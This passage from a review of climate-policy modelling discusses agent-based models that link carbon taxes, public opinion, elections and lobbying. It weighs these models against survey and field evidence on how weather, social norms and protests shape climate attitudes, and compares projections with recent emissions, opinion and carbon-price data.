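In the same regression, concern was higher when a country had a larger share of green energy, which Lackner and colleagues interpret as a sign of lobbying. It could equally mean that concerned voters choose governments that build wind farms, or that people get used to renewable energy once they live with it. The data would look much the same in all three cases, so this result doesn't establish the lobbying channel.

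### 133 ways to tax carbon

For the main experiment, Lackner and colleagues combined five starting years, from 2020 to 2040, with five rates of increase. That gave 25 taxes without any plan for the revenue. They took the nine most ambitious of these, which combined an early start with at least a medium rate of increase, and added two uses for the money:

- **Dividends:** the government pays out 10%, 50% or 100% of the revenue in equal amounts. This gave 27 pathways.
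- **Subsidies and dividends:** the government first covers 20%, 50% or 80% of the cost of new green plants, and then pays out whatever remains of the same three shares of revenue. This gave 81 pathways.

They ran each pathway 100 times. A tax high enough to meet the EU's climate goals caused an unemployment crisis when the government kept the revenue. With the steepest tax, starting in 2020, the average share of opponents between 2020 and 2035 was 16% higher than with a very weak, late tax or none at all, and the share of supporters was 3% lower.

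Opinion then turned as green plants replaced fossil ones, jobs came back, and green companies could reach more households than fossil companies. In later years, the steep tax had more supporters and fewer opponents than the weak one, but average support from 2020 to 2050 was about the same for both. A very low tax avoided the crisis but left the fossil industry with enough power to keep campaigning against climate policy.

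Lackner and colleagues call the turn a positive social tipping point. That term may be too strong, because the pressures on households changed direction at about the same time, and opinion could have followed them without reinforcing itself. Social influence did enlarge the change, though. When Lackner and colleagues added up the influences on everyone who changed their mind, other people's opinions had the largest total effect.

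Dividends increased support by sustaining household spending, which saved jobs. They also sped up the energy transition slightly. The best policy started the steepest tax in 2020. It used the revenue to pay 80% of the cost of new green plants and distributed the rest as dividends. The subsidy shortened the time that energy was expensive and shifted lobbying power to green companies sooner. Starting the same package in 2035 produced less support over the period.

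Households in the model have no income, energy bill or sense of fairness, so a dividend can affect their opinion only if it prevents unemployment or speeds up the transition. Real people might support the tax because they receive a cheque, or resent it because their heating bill has doubled, even if they still have a job. The finding that subsidies should come before dividends therefore depends on how each affects employment and energy, and it could change if the households in the model also cared about who pays.

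### How much depends on lobbying

To test the ranking, Lackner and colleagues set each of the four parameters to either end of its confidence interval. They cut the intervals at zero so that no effect could change direction. This gave 16 combinations, plus the original estimates.

The ambitious package came first in the nine of the 17 cases where lobbying had any effect, and in no others. In four of the other eight, where unemployment had its strongest effect, a very weak tax introduced very late was the most popular policy, and the ambitious package did much worse. In the remaining four, the ambitious package finished close behind the winner.

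The claim that strong action would also be the most popular action thus depends on a parameter that can't be distinguished from zero in the survey data. The package still decarbonises the energy sector in every case, unlike the weak tax. It also still ranked first when Lackner and colleagues added biased assimilation, changed the rest of the world's emissions or drew the social networks differently.

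Homophily had a smaller effect here than in some of the imitation models. When households mixed mainly with others like themselves, opposition rose less after a tax without recycling, because fewer people heard from those who had turned against it. Homophily also made opposition fall faster under the ambitious package, because former opponents were still linked to other opponents and could persuade them.

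### What the one-way link makes clear

Lackner and colleagues deliberately left out feedback from opinion to policy. Every tax runs to 2050 regardless of public support, so any difference in support between pathways must come from the policies. If opinion could change policy, the less popular tax might end after six years, and the comparison would then be between a tax and no tax.

The one-way link also made the opinion module easier to test. The module takes four numbers a year as input and works the same way wherever they come from, so the modellers could fit it using real statistics before connecting it to DSK. In a two-way model, an error in either half soon affects both, which makes its source harder to find.

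Lackner and colleagues argue that a return path would change the policy but not how people respond to a given policy. This is true of the households in their model, which have no expectations about the future, but less certain for real people and firms. An energy company that expects the next government to scrap the carbon tax has less reason to build green plants today, so the tax would raise energy prices by the same amount but the transition would be slower. The recovery in the model therefore depends on everyone being able to rely on the tax.

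It also depends on getting through the early years. Lackner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether a tax would destroy its own support before opinion turns, and they consider it too risky for governments to count on opinion improving in time.

### When voters can repeal the policy

Governments do reverse climate policy after elections. Flavia Ginefra of the London School of Economics gives the example of the United States, which withdrew from international agreements following the elections of 2016 and 2024. Di Benedetto, Wieners and von der Heydt (2024), in *Feasible climate policies in a democracy with a climate-denying party*, added such reversals to an earlier version of DSK. A green party introduces an ambitious climate policy when it wins, and a brown party abolishes it when it wins. Elections take place every four years, and the green party's chance of winning is:

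P(green) = 0.5 + αT − σ[β(U − U₀) + γ(U − U₋₁) + εN]

T is global warming, and α is set so that 3 °C of warming gives the green party an extra 12 percentage points. U is average unemployment during the last term, U₀ is what it would have been without climate policy, and U₋₁ is unemployment in the term before. N, the number of consecutive terms the governing party has held office, is included because voters tend to tire of any government. σ is 1 if the green party is in power and −1 if the brown party is. Voters therefore punish whichever party governs during high or rising unemployment, and reward it when unemployment falls. The modellers estimated β from betting odds on American presidential elections and assumed γ was the same.

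They then compared three versions of the same high carbon tax:

| Who governs | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| The green party, always | 1.8 °C |
| Either party, decided by a coin flip every four years | 3.0 °C |
| Either party, with voters reacting to unemployment and warming | 3.5 °C |

The coin flip is a clever control because it separates two effects of democracy that are easy to confuse. Interrupting the policy at random adds 1.2 °C and the voters' reaction adds another 0.5 °C, so most of the extra warming in this model comes from the policy stopping and starting, not from the backlash.

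Interruptions do so much harm because the fossil plants built during them last for 60 years. When the brown party abolishes the tax, the economy recovers from the slump, demand for energy jumps, and the energy company builds fossil plants to meet it. In one run, the green party governed from 2022 to 2025, unemployment rose, and the party's chance of re-election fell to 30%. It lost, and the brown party got the credit for the recovery that followed.

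Protecting jobs solves only part of this problem. When the green party spent the tax revenue on wage subsidies, unemployment stayed close to normal and voters no longer punished it for job losses. Warming still reached about 3 °C, because the party kept losing elections for other reasons and the tax had no effect while the party was out of office.

The policies that did better had effects that lasted after they ended. One combined a ban on new fossil plants, announced 16 years in advance, with a carbon tax on only the machine-making industry. During the notice period, the energy company built green plants and improved the technology. A brown government could delay the ban, but the green plants and cheaper technology would remain. Adding a modest carbon tax on electricity and spending the revenue on green plants gave the fastest transition and the smallest loss from elections.

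The temperatures are not forecasts. Di Benedetto and colleagues say they aim to explore how the system behaves, not to make exact predictions. The model contains one country, whose emissions determine global warming, so each election in effect decides climate policy for the whole world. With many countries, some would keep their policies while others dropped them, so the interruptions would partly average out. Real governments also need time to dismantle a law.

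The two uses of DSK also model backlash differently. In the model by Lackner and colleagues, people who lose their jobs become less concerned about climate change. In the election model, voters may remove a government that presided over high unemployment even if they are as concerned about the climate as ever. A policy can therefore be repealed without anyone changing their mind about the climate, so stable support in surveys protects it less than it seems to.

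### Elections and opinion in the same model

The two teams have since combined their work in *Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment modelling* (Di Benedetto, Lackner and colleagues, 2026). In the combined model, households form opinions through the four channels and vote for a green or a brown party every four years. This adds a causal path that neither earlier model had. A carbon tax can lose the green party votes by raising unemployment, but it can also strengthen green companies, whose campaigns win votes back.

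The modellers compared several kinds of population, such as one that changes its opinion easily and one that mostly follows lobbyists. Populations that reacted more strongly tended to produce a stronger backlash. Lobbying delayed the transition. Carbon taxes on their own were the policy most sensitive to backlash and lobbying. Policy packages that included a ban on new fossil-fuel plants were more feasible across the scenarios, though none was safe from political reversal. These early results show the direction of the effects but not their size, so we can't yet tell how often the recovery that Lackner and colleagues found would arrive before voters ended the tax.

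### Other ways to close the loop

Elections let opinion change policy abruptly. Other researchers have used more gradual mechanisms, and the choice of mechanism largely determines what kind of failure their models can produce.

| Model | How opinion affects policy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lackner and colleagues | It doesn't | Support falls and later recovers |
| Di Benedetto and colleagues | Voters can replace the government, which ends the policy | Interruptions lock in fossil plants |
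| Konc and colleagues | A regulator adjusts how strict the policy is | A gradually rising tax gets the most support |
| Sordi and Dávila-Fernández | The mix of supporters and opponents sets the tax rate | The economy and attitudes can move in cycles |

Konc and colleagues (2022) connected three modules. The first calculates a policy's effects on the economy, the second uses these effects to calculate public support for the policy, and the third lets a regulator make the policy stricter or weaker in response. As Lackner and colleagues summarise it, people in this model judge a carbon tax by whether it works, whether it is fair and what it costs them. The DSK households do not consider any of these. A tax that rose gradually and returned the revenue mainly to poorer households had the most support.

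In slides, van den Bergh (2025) describes a related approach in which a policymaker chooses the path of a carbon tax over time while staying within a carbon budget and above a minimum level of public support. This can show whether an acceptable path exists. But the policymaker has to know in advance how the public will react, and support never falls below the minimum, so the approach can't represent a government that misjudges its voters and has its policy repealed.

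The model by Sordi and Dávila-Fernández (2023) divides the population into supporters and opponents of a carbon tax, and their numbers determine the tax rate. A higher rate slows investment but encourages firms to save energy. Attitudes then respond to unemployment, energy efficiency and other people. According to Lackner and colleagues, a society can settle into a state where most people oppose the tax, but this state can disappear if people respond strongly enough to falling emissions. Opinion and the economy may then keep rising and falling together. A one-way model, in which the tax doesn't respond to attitudes, couldn't produce these cycles.

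The preprint *Political feasibility constraints global mitigation pathways* links a global integrated assessment model to the politics of 57 regions, so that each affects the other from 2015 to 2100. Each region has a government and 1,000 voting households, and governments balance international negotiations against what their voters will accept. In the simulations, early opposition locked regions into weak policies, and support didn't recover enough to reverse this even as climate change became more obvious. The Paris targets were met only with extreme combinations of concern, patience and solidarity with other countries.

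This result is compatible with what Lackner and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. In their model, opinion recovers because the tax stays in place and transforms the energy industry. If early opposition prevents a strict policy, the fossil industry keeps its assets and nothing causes opinion to recover. The studies disagree about whether governments can keep a policy that voters oppose for a decade or so. That depends on political institutions, which neither study measured directly.

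### Extending, linking or starting again

*Societal Transformations in Models for Energy and Climate Policy* (Trutnevyte, Hirt and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three ways for modellers and social scientists to work together. In "bridging", they work separately and exchange ideas about shared concepts. In "iterating", social scientists write a storyline, modellers turn it into numbers, and the results may lead both to revise the story. In "merging", modellers put social processes into the model's equations. All the models in this section use merging. This lets modellers calculate the effect of a backlash, but requires them to reduce a complicated social process to something as simple as a score.

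Trutnevyte and colleagues think merging works best when researchers have first found a simple pattern that holds across many cases. Their example is learning by doing, which researchers measured for many technologies and countries before it became common in energy models. Nobody has comparable evidence for how unemployment affects support for climate policy, and the wide intervals in the fit by Lackner and colleagues reflect that.

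Modellers can combine models by adding a feature to an existing model, linking separate models or building a new one. The election rule in DSK is an added feature that took only one equation. Filatova and colleagues compare this approach to adding a few brushstrokes to a finished painting, because it is quick but leaves the weaknesses of the original in place. They favour linking tested models, as long as the modellers understand each part well enough to interpret the combined results. Linking models also raises several practical problems.

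**Time steps.** The modellers calibrated DSK to quarterly data, but its households change their opinions once a year and elections come every four years. One of the linked models that Filatova and colleagues describe exchanges data every year between an economic model and households deciding how to protect themselves from climate damage. Another updates each region's negotiating position every five years. A five-year step may suit international negotiations, but a protest movement like the one in France in 2018 can start, defeat a tax and fade within a single step.

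**Averages and individuals.** When a macro model supplies only an average, the modeller has to decide which individuals are above it and which are below. Lackner and colleagues distributed unemployment at random across the EU. A real carbon tax would hit some regions and industries much harder than others, and people there would mostly know others in the same position. Because random job losses disperse the anger, the model may understate how intense a local backlash would be. Turning thousands of opinions into one government policy is just as difficult, because the result depends on whether the government follows the average, the majority or the most determined minority.

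Two modules can measure warming from different starting points. Lackner and colleagues define warming relative to pre-industrial times in their equations, but the temperature data they use for fitting are relative to the 1901–2000 average, which was almost 0.2 °C warmer. Such series need to be converted to the same starting point before they are combined. With a fixed baseline, a mismatch of that size would add about 0.04 to every household's score each year, twice the fitted strength of lobbying.

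The order in which the program updates the economy and public opinion can change policy for a whole term of government. Suppose a tax causes layoffs in an election year. If the program updates the economy first, people vote after the layoffs and may remove the government. If it updates opinion first, they vote based on last year's employment, and the government stays in power for another four years. Running the model both ways would show how much the order matters.

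Joining the models can count one effect twice. Unemployment lowers support in the opinion module and the green party's chances in the election rule, so simply adding the two would make voters react twice to the same layoffs. Warming also appears in both, with the opposite effect. Some overlap is harder to see. If the modellers estimated the influence of friends from surveys taken during a recession, they may have partly measured a shared fear of losing work. The safest approach is to refit the combined model as a whole, because parameters fitted to each part separately may be wrong once the parts are joined.

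Building a single new model avoids some of these problems. FRIDA, the model behind the study of food demand mentioned earlier, calculates population, the economy, energy, land use, climate and behaviour together for the whole world. Its parts use the same time steps and definitions, and each can respond to the others throughout a run. But it works with global totals and averages, so it doesn't represent neighbours persuading each other or a government losing an election in a particular country. Filatova and colleagues also warn that large new models take a long time to build and to gain policymakers' trust, and that their many interacting parts make results hard to explain.

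Trutnevyte and colleagues consider hindcasts essential for either kind of model. Their example is the British electricity sector between 1990 and 2014, where the real transition cost 16% more than the cheapest one in an energy model. Part of the gap came from unforeseen environmental concerns and from governments with aims other than low cost. A model with voters should be able to account for some of that gap, and running it over the same years without them would show how much.

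## Survey and field evidence on the links the models assume

Researchers have tested some of the links in coupled models directly, using surveys, social media posts, election results and experiments. They have the most evidence on the link from weather to opinion, and most careful studies of it find a small effect or none. They have much less evidence on how opinion turns into policy, although the setting that represents this step, status quo bias, was among those that mattered most in the model by Moore and colleagues.

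### From weather to opinion

*How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on this link, 52 of them about the United States. In 32 of the papers, people reported whether they had experienced unusual weather, and in 27 of those, people who said they had also tended to be more concerned about climate change. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to remember a summer as hot, so their opinions may have shaped their memories.

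Comparing opinion with measured weather avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Several of the 51 papers that did so found more concern after a warm day or week, though the effect was small and soon faded. In the largest American dataset, with 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, people worried slightly more where average annual temperatures were higher. The few studies that followed opinion over time generally found little or no effect. For example, monthly temperatures did not predict how Americans' opinions changed between 2008 and 2011.

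Measured weather can still mislead. Howe and colleagues give the example of a cold spell in the central United States while the coasts are warm. The two areas vote differently regardless of the weather, so a simple comparison would make cold weather look like a cause of climate scepticism. A causal estimate has to compare people in the same place over time, or similar people who did and did not experience the event.

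*Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) uses the timing of Californian wildfires to estimate their effect on votes on costly climate-related ballot measures rather than on survey answers. A recent fire raised support by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 km and had almost no effect beyond 15 km. The increase was concentrated in Democratic areas and close to zero in Republican ones. This fits the suggestion in *Extreme weather experience and climate change opinion* (Howe, 2021) that extreme weather may reinforce the views of people who are already worried, while others misread it or blame something else.

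Visconti and Young (2024), in *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change*, used a survey of the same Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014. They compared people whose county had had a federally declared disaster with people whose county had not, and checked that opinion in the two groups had moved in parallel beforehand. Floods, hurricanes and severe storms had no detectable effect. Fires raised the average answer by 0.08 points on a five-point scale, or 0.06 standard deviations, but the effect had disappeared a year later.

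Even the effect of fires is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.155, and Visconti and Young tested four kinds of disaster at two points in time, so one barely significant result could be due to chance. The small effect is still compatible with the Californian finding, because many people in a county with a declared fire live more than 15 km from the flames, and including them would dilute a strong local effect.

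A change of 0.06 standard deviations moves roughly two people in a hundred across the middle of a scale. Pew's ten-country median for concern about climate change rose by 21 points between 2013 and 2020, so direct experience of disasters probably explains little of that rise. Modellers who fit the rise with a model in which warming is the only outside influence on opinion may therefore credit warming with a change that came from news coverage, campaigns or party leaders.

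Some findings also conflict with how the models represent perception. Howe and colleagues report in their review that after the unusually cold British winter of late 2010, three times as many people saw the cold as evidence for climate change as saw it as evidence against. In the model that Larson and colleagues used, cold years lower support. One British winter is limited evidence, but it suggests that even the direction of the effect may depend on how people explain the cold.

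The review gives partial support to biased assimilation. In a randomised experiment, people generally recognised large temperature anomalies whatever they believed about global warming, but classified smaller ones to fit those beliefs. The bias may therefore weaken as the weather becomes more extreme, whereas the model by Moore and colleagues keeps the strength of the bias fixed throughout a run.

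The state of the economy may affect climate attitudes more than the weather does. In data from 28 European countries, which the review also covers, the economy had a significant effect on attitudes to cutting emissions, and annual temperature did not. Similarly, Lackner and colleagues found in their own regression that concern was lower after periods of high national unemployment.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

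The best evidence for a shifting baseline comes from Twitter. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about weather with that week's temperature, the temperature in the same week in the 1980s, and the temperatures of the previous 15 years.

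People posted more about cold weather when it was colder than usual for the place and season. But after a county had more than five years in a row of the same unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Posts about unusual heat faded even faster, although this estimate was less precise and became much weaker when the researchers included places with dry heat. The pattern suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and that years two to four count most. The coupled model that Moore later helped to build uses this study's weights for its shifting baseline.

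The researchers then applied this baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future. Although the country warmed a great deal over the century, 26% of years were colder than people would have expected.

The study measured how often people mention the weather, so it doesn't show that they stop believing in climate change after five hot summers. Someone might stop posting about the heat because everyone already knows about it. Posts that didn't mention the weather were still more negative in extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, so people had not stopped minding. A model in which people stop noticing warming once it is familiar therefore assumes more than these data support. Evidence on belief is mixed. Howe and colleagues report that residents of Florida did not notice five-year rises in local temperature, but also that three American studies linked ten-year summer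 warming trends to belief in human-caused warming.

### Whether people connect the weather with climate change

Experience might affect opinion only when people blame climate change for what happened. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, using a survey of 71,922 people in 68 countries. They asked respondents how much climate change had increased the impact of droughts, floods, storms and other events in their country, and how strongly they supported five climate policies. They also calculated the share of each country's population affected by seven kinds of extreme weather over recent decades.

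People who blamed climate change more supported the policies more. For five of the seven kinds of event, a country's exposure did not predict support. Support was higher in countries more exposed to wildfires and lower in those more exposed to heavy rain, but both relationships disappeared when the researchers controlled for land area and general belief in climate change.

These are correlations, and Cologna and colleagues acknowledge that supporting climate policy may lead people to blame climate change for a storm. The exposure measure describes whole countries over decades, so it can't show whether a particular flood changed the minds of the people it hit, or whether a recent increase in floods changed a country's opinion.

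Exposure to heatwaves and tropical cyclones mattered more for climate policy support among people who blamed climate change for extreme weather. For droughts, floods and wildfires, it mattered more among people who did not, perhaps because those who did already supported the policies. It would therefore be premature for a model to assume that extreme weather affects support only when people blame it on climate change.

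### From other people's views to one's own

Most opinion models assume that people respond to what others actually think or do, but people respond to what they believe others think, which can be very different. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and found that 69% would give 1% of their income to fight global warming. They also asked people to guess how many others in their country would do so. The average guess was 43%, according to Our World in Data, and people guessed too low in every country.

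This gap is large enough to reverse the effect of norms in Bury and colleagues' imitation equation. With a norm strength δ of 1, the norm term δ(2x − 1) is +0.38 at the true share of 69%, which encourages mitigation, and −0.14 at the perceived share of 43%, which discourages it. The models described so far use the true share.

The gap also suggests that simply telling people the real figure may increase support. In one survey experiment, correcting people's beliefs about others raised support for climate policy. But such experiments usually measure opinion soon after people read the correct number, so they provide little evidence about whether the change lasts or spreads to others.

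People also learn what others think from protests. *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* uses a German household survey to compare people interviewed before a climate protest with people interviewed after it, and finds more concern in the second group. Because the timing of an interview is largely accidental, this is better evidence than a correlation between friends' opinions, since friends may agree because they chose each other or read the same news. But a protest also brings news coverage and political reactions, so the result doesn't measure how persuasive one person is in conversation, which is the number an opinion module needs.

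### From opinion to policy

Moore and colleagues argue that policy can't be a simple linear function of public opinion, because political institutions and interest groups come between the two. To choose a value for their status quo bias setting, a modeller needs to know how large a majority it takes to change policy in each country and how long the change takes. Cologna and colleagues cite research on European energy policy as evidence that public support can drive what governments do, and other work showing that policymakers often respond to public demand. These findings support including the link, but they don't provide either number.

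Sam Rowan, a political scientist at Concordia University, tested the link from weather to policy directly. According to the Niskanen Center, an American think tank that interviewed him, temperature shocks and natural disasters don't seem to produce climate policy reforms at any level of government anywhere in the world. This could mean that governments ignore the public, but it could equally mean that disasters hardly change what the public wants, as most of the opinion studies suggest. To test how responsive governments are, researchers would need to study changes in opinion caused by something other than weather.

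Public demand for climate action is also hard to reconcile with a simple link between opinion and policy. Andre and colleagues found that 89% of people want more political action on climate change. If a majority that large were enough, climate policy should be getting stricter almost everywhere, yet the United States has twice withdrawn from international climate agreements after an election. Either institutions hold back even an overwhelming majority, or people who want action in general may not support a particular law. The survey by Cologna and colleagues suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right, since only 29% of people strongly supported higher taxes on fossil fuels.

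### From stated support to costly behaviour

None of the 73 papers that Howe and colleagues reviewed measured an actual change in behaviour. The California votes are closer to behaviour because the ballot measures were costly, but each voter pays only a small part of the cost, and only if the measure passes.

Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues (2026), in *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, had 1,451 Americans choose repeatedly between two options that differed in the bonus they would receive and the carbon emissions they would cause. The researchers made the emissions real by trading emission certificates. They had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

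The odds of a climate-friendly choice were about twice as high for Democrats as for Republicans. If a Republican made such a choice 40% of the time, for example, a comparable Democrat would do so about 58% of the time. Extreme weather in the participant's county did not measurably change this gap, whether measured over the previous 30 days or over longer periods of up to a year. People who blamed extreme weather on climate change made more climate-friendly choices, but the researchers again could not tell whether the belief or the choices came first.

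*Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* measured both opinion and behaviour in 935 climate sceptics, who each read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or a control article. Reading about climate change raised their sense of its urgency by 0.23 standard deviations. An overall index that gave equal weight to belief, policy support, personal action and a donation rose by only 0.07, so the last three can have risen by no more than about 0.02 on average.

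The experiment used a single article, which is a weak intervention, and tested it on sceptics, who are hard to persuade. Even so, belief changed at least ten times as much as the average of policy support, action and donations. In the imitation equation, however, anyone who is persuaded stops emitting at once. A separate parameter for how much a change in opinion changes behaviour would be more realistic, and this experiment suggests starting with a low value.

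### Who counts as a supporter

Modellers also have to decide how many people support climate policy at the start of a run. Surveys rarely ask exactly what a model requires, so modellers choose a substitute, and the choice has a large effect on the number:

| Source of the figure | Who counts as a supporter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew surveys, used by Moore and colleagues | People who call climate change a major threat to their country | 71% |
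| Eurobarometer, used by Lackner and colleagues | People who rate its seriousness 10 out of 10 | Varies by country |
| Several global estimates, used by Larson and colleagues | Drawn at random for each run | Centred on 50% |
| Andre and colleagues | People who would give 1% of their income | 69% |
| Andre and colleagues | People who want more political action | 89% |
| Cologna and colleagues | People who strongly support higher taxes on fossil fuels | 29% |
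| Cologna and colleagues | People who strongly support protecting forests and land | 82% |

Some of the variation comes from the countries covered, since the Pew figure describes rich countries and the survey by Cologna and colleagues includes many poorer ones. But the last two rows come from the same survey, so most of the 53-point difference between them must reflect which policy the question named. People like policies with visible benefits and dislike paying taxes. The models by Moore and colleagues and by Lackner and colleagues both simulate a carbon price, so the question about fossil fuel taxes matches them most closely.

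Even the answers to that question can't be reduced to a single level of support. 29% supported higher fossil fuel taxes "very much", 41% "moderately" and 30% not at all. Suppose that, because of status quo bias, the price rises only once supporters lead opponents by 30 points. If the moderate group counts as neutral, supporters trail by one point and the price doesn't rise. Counting that group as supportive gives a 40-point lead, so the price starts to rise immediately. With the Pew figure, the lead is at least 42 points, because no more than 29% can be opponents.

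Larson and colleagues used a range of starting values, which is better than a single figure because the results then include this uncertainty, but the range doesn't settle who counts as a supporter. A survey that put the Pew question, the ten-point scale and a question about a specific carbon tax to the same people would show how to convert one measure into another. It would be cheap compared with most of the research described here.

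### Three explanations for the same slow change

Even a perfect measure of support would leave the problem of identifiability. Suppose half the population supports climate policy and the share is rising by one percentage point a year. For simplicity, suppose also that nobody ever stops supporting it, and that each person has one conversation about climate policy a year. At least three explanations fit:

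- **Weak persuasion.** People mix freely, so half of an unconvinced person's conversations are with supporters, but each of these has only a 4% chance of changing the person's mind. The yearly gain is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.01, or one point.
- **Strong social separation.** A conversation with a supporter has a 20% chance of changing someone's mind, but only one in ten conversations crosses the divide. The gain is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01.
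- **A shifting baseline.** Conversations have no effect. Each degree of warming that people notice would convince 22% of the unconvinced every year, but they compare the weather with recent years and notice only 0.09 °C. The gain is 0.5 × 0.22 × 0.09, which is again about 0.01.

A survey of total support can't tell these societies apart, but they would respond very differently to the same intervention:

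| Explanation | Gain per year now | If the two sides mixed freely | If people noticed all 1.2 °C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak persuasion | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Strong social separation | 1 point | 5 points | 1 point |
| Shifting baseline | 1 point | 1 point | 13 points |

A modeller who picked the wrong explanation could reproduce the past perfectly and still recommend a policy with no effect. More years of the same totals would help tell the explanations apart only if one of the conditions changed. For example, a sudden jump in temperature would raise support quickly in the third society but not in the other two.

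### What repeated interviews could settle

Lackner and colleagues criticise earlier opinion models on similar grounds. They write that modellers either used no data or relied on surveys from a single point in time, and often a single country, which makes the parameters very difficult to identify. They fit their own model to four Eurobarometer surveys across 26 countries, which is a clear improvement. But Eurobarometer interviews a new sample of people each time, so it records how many people hold each opinion but not who changed their mind.

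The same totals can result from very different amounts of change. If support rises from 50% to 51%, one person in a hundred may have become a supporter while nobody else changed their mind, or ten may have become supporters while nine stopped. Opinion is much more volatile in the second case, and a recession or a rise in fuel prices could turn the public against a carbon tax far sooner.

Researchers could compare the three explanations directly by interviewing the same people repeatedly, asking whom they talk to, and matching each person to local weather records. If persuasion is weak, unconvinced people with many supportive friends would change their minds only slightly more often than others. If separation is strong, few unconvinced people would have such friends, but those who did would change their minds often. If the baseline shifts, friends would make no difference, and people would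 change their minds after years warmer than the recent average.

It takes at least three rounds of interviews to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people. *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress*, a study based on a large British household survey, had climate questions from only two rounds, so it could not do this. Visconti and Young had three rounds, which let them check that the groups they compared had been moving in parallel before a disaster.

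Repeated interviews wouldn't completely separate persuasion from shared experience, because friends often live in the same place and lose their jobs in the same recession. Experiments can help. If researchers tell a random half of the participants how many people support a carbon tax and interview everyone again a year later, any difference between the halves must come from that information. Interviewing the participants' friends as well would show whether the information spread to them.

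Even with better data, it would still be unclear what the numbers on a survey scale mean. Many opinion models let people move part of the way toward each other, which treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. Suppose two people who rate the seriousness of climate change at 6 and 10 meet and both move to 8. The conversation has removed a supporter if only a 10 counts as support, but added one if an 8 is enough. Modellers can check whether the cutoff affects their results by repeating their runs with different cutoffs, as Lackner and colleagues did. They can also ask people about the decision that the model simulates, such as whether they would vote for a particular tax.

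## Checks against later events, and the case for keeping society outside the model

Moore and colleagues' projections start in 2020, so we can now compare them with about six years of emissions, surveys and carbon prices. Emissions are close to the model's most common path, and carbon prices have kept rising. But concern about climate change has fallen in many rich countries, and some governments have repealed policies in circumstances where the model would have projected stricter ones.

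### Emissions

On the modal path, which nearly half the runs followed, fossil fuel emissions are 38 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2030, and total emissions peak in the early 2030s. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% less than in 2025. Fossil fuel emissions have therefore reached the path's 2030 level early, and would match it in 2030 if they stayed flat. Total CO2 emissions, which include deforestation, are still rising, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes.

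This match is weak evidence for the model. Total CO2 emissions have grown by only 0.3% a year over the past decade, so a forecast of no change would have been wrong by only about 3% after ten years. Even the direction of the latest change is uncertain, since Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Part of the projected fall comes from the conflict in Iran, which disrupted oil supplies and was unrelated to voters' views on the climate.

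The reasons for the slowdown also differ from those in the model. Moore and colleagues let opinion in rich countries drive climate policy there, and the rest of the world follows the same path some years later. According to the Global Carbon Project, China accounts for half of the emissions now avoided through renewable energy and electric vehicles. The model can therefore produce roughly the right total for the wrong reasons, and its total could diverge from actual emissions later.

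### Opinion

Pew has repeated its question about the threat of climate change twice since 2020. In 2022, 75% of people across 19 countries called it a major threat, and concern in 11 European countries was the highest in a decade, according to ASLA's *New global survey climate change is the top threat* (2022). In 2025 the median across 25 countries was 67%, and Pew Research Center's *Global climate change as a threat* (2025) reports significant falls in many high-income countries. The 2022 and 2025 figures cover different sets of countries, but NRI Affairs' *Worries about climate change are waning in many well off nations* reports that the share fell from 73% to 66% across the same 16 high-income countries.

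A fall of seven points is larger than the model's average error of 5.4 points when predicting a missing year. The direction is a bigger problem than the size, because support in the model tends to rise as the world warms. The fall also spanned the El Niño of 2023–24, a natural warming of the Pacific that temporarily raises global temperature. If hot years strongly increased concern, the effect would probably have been visible then.

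The fit to 2013–2020 had already pointed toward a weak effect of this kind. It favoured settings in which perceived weather had little influence on people's opinions, supporters and opponents mixed slightly less than average, and few people changed sides. Those settings could explain why hot years didn't raise support much, but don't explain why support fell.

Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* suggests one reason. It describes a survey of 33 countries and territories by the consultancy GlobeScan, in which concern fell between 2024 and 2025 everywhere except Japan and France. GlobeScan's chief executive, Chris Coulter, attributes this partly to politicians and business leaders talking about climate change less. The model doesn't include leaders' influence on the public, or the wars and rising prices that compete for people's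 attention. Its closest equivalent is the feedback from laws to opinion, through which repealing a law could lower support.

Not every survey shows a decline. *The hidden consensus on climate change* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026) reports that three in four adults worldwide see climate change as a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, the highest share the foundation's poll has recorded. In the United States, Gallup found that 44% of adults worry about climate change a great deal, close to the 2020 record of 46% (Jones, 2026, *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*).

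The first of these results combines strong and moderate concern, so it doesn't contradict Pew's. Pew's 67% rises to 91% if we include people who see a minor threat. Concern may be spreading in poorer countries while becoming less intense in richer ones. A modeller would then record a loss of support if they counted only the most concerned as supporters, but might record a gain if they included the moderately concerned.

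### Carbon prices and repeals

Moore and colleagues published their projected carbon prices only as a graph, but they describe the price on the modal path as rising through the 2020s and 2030s. The direction has been right so far. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) puts the average price at nearly $21 per tonne, double the price a decade ago.

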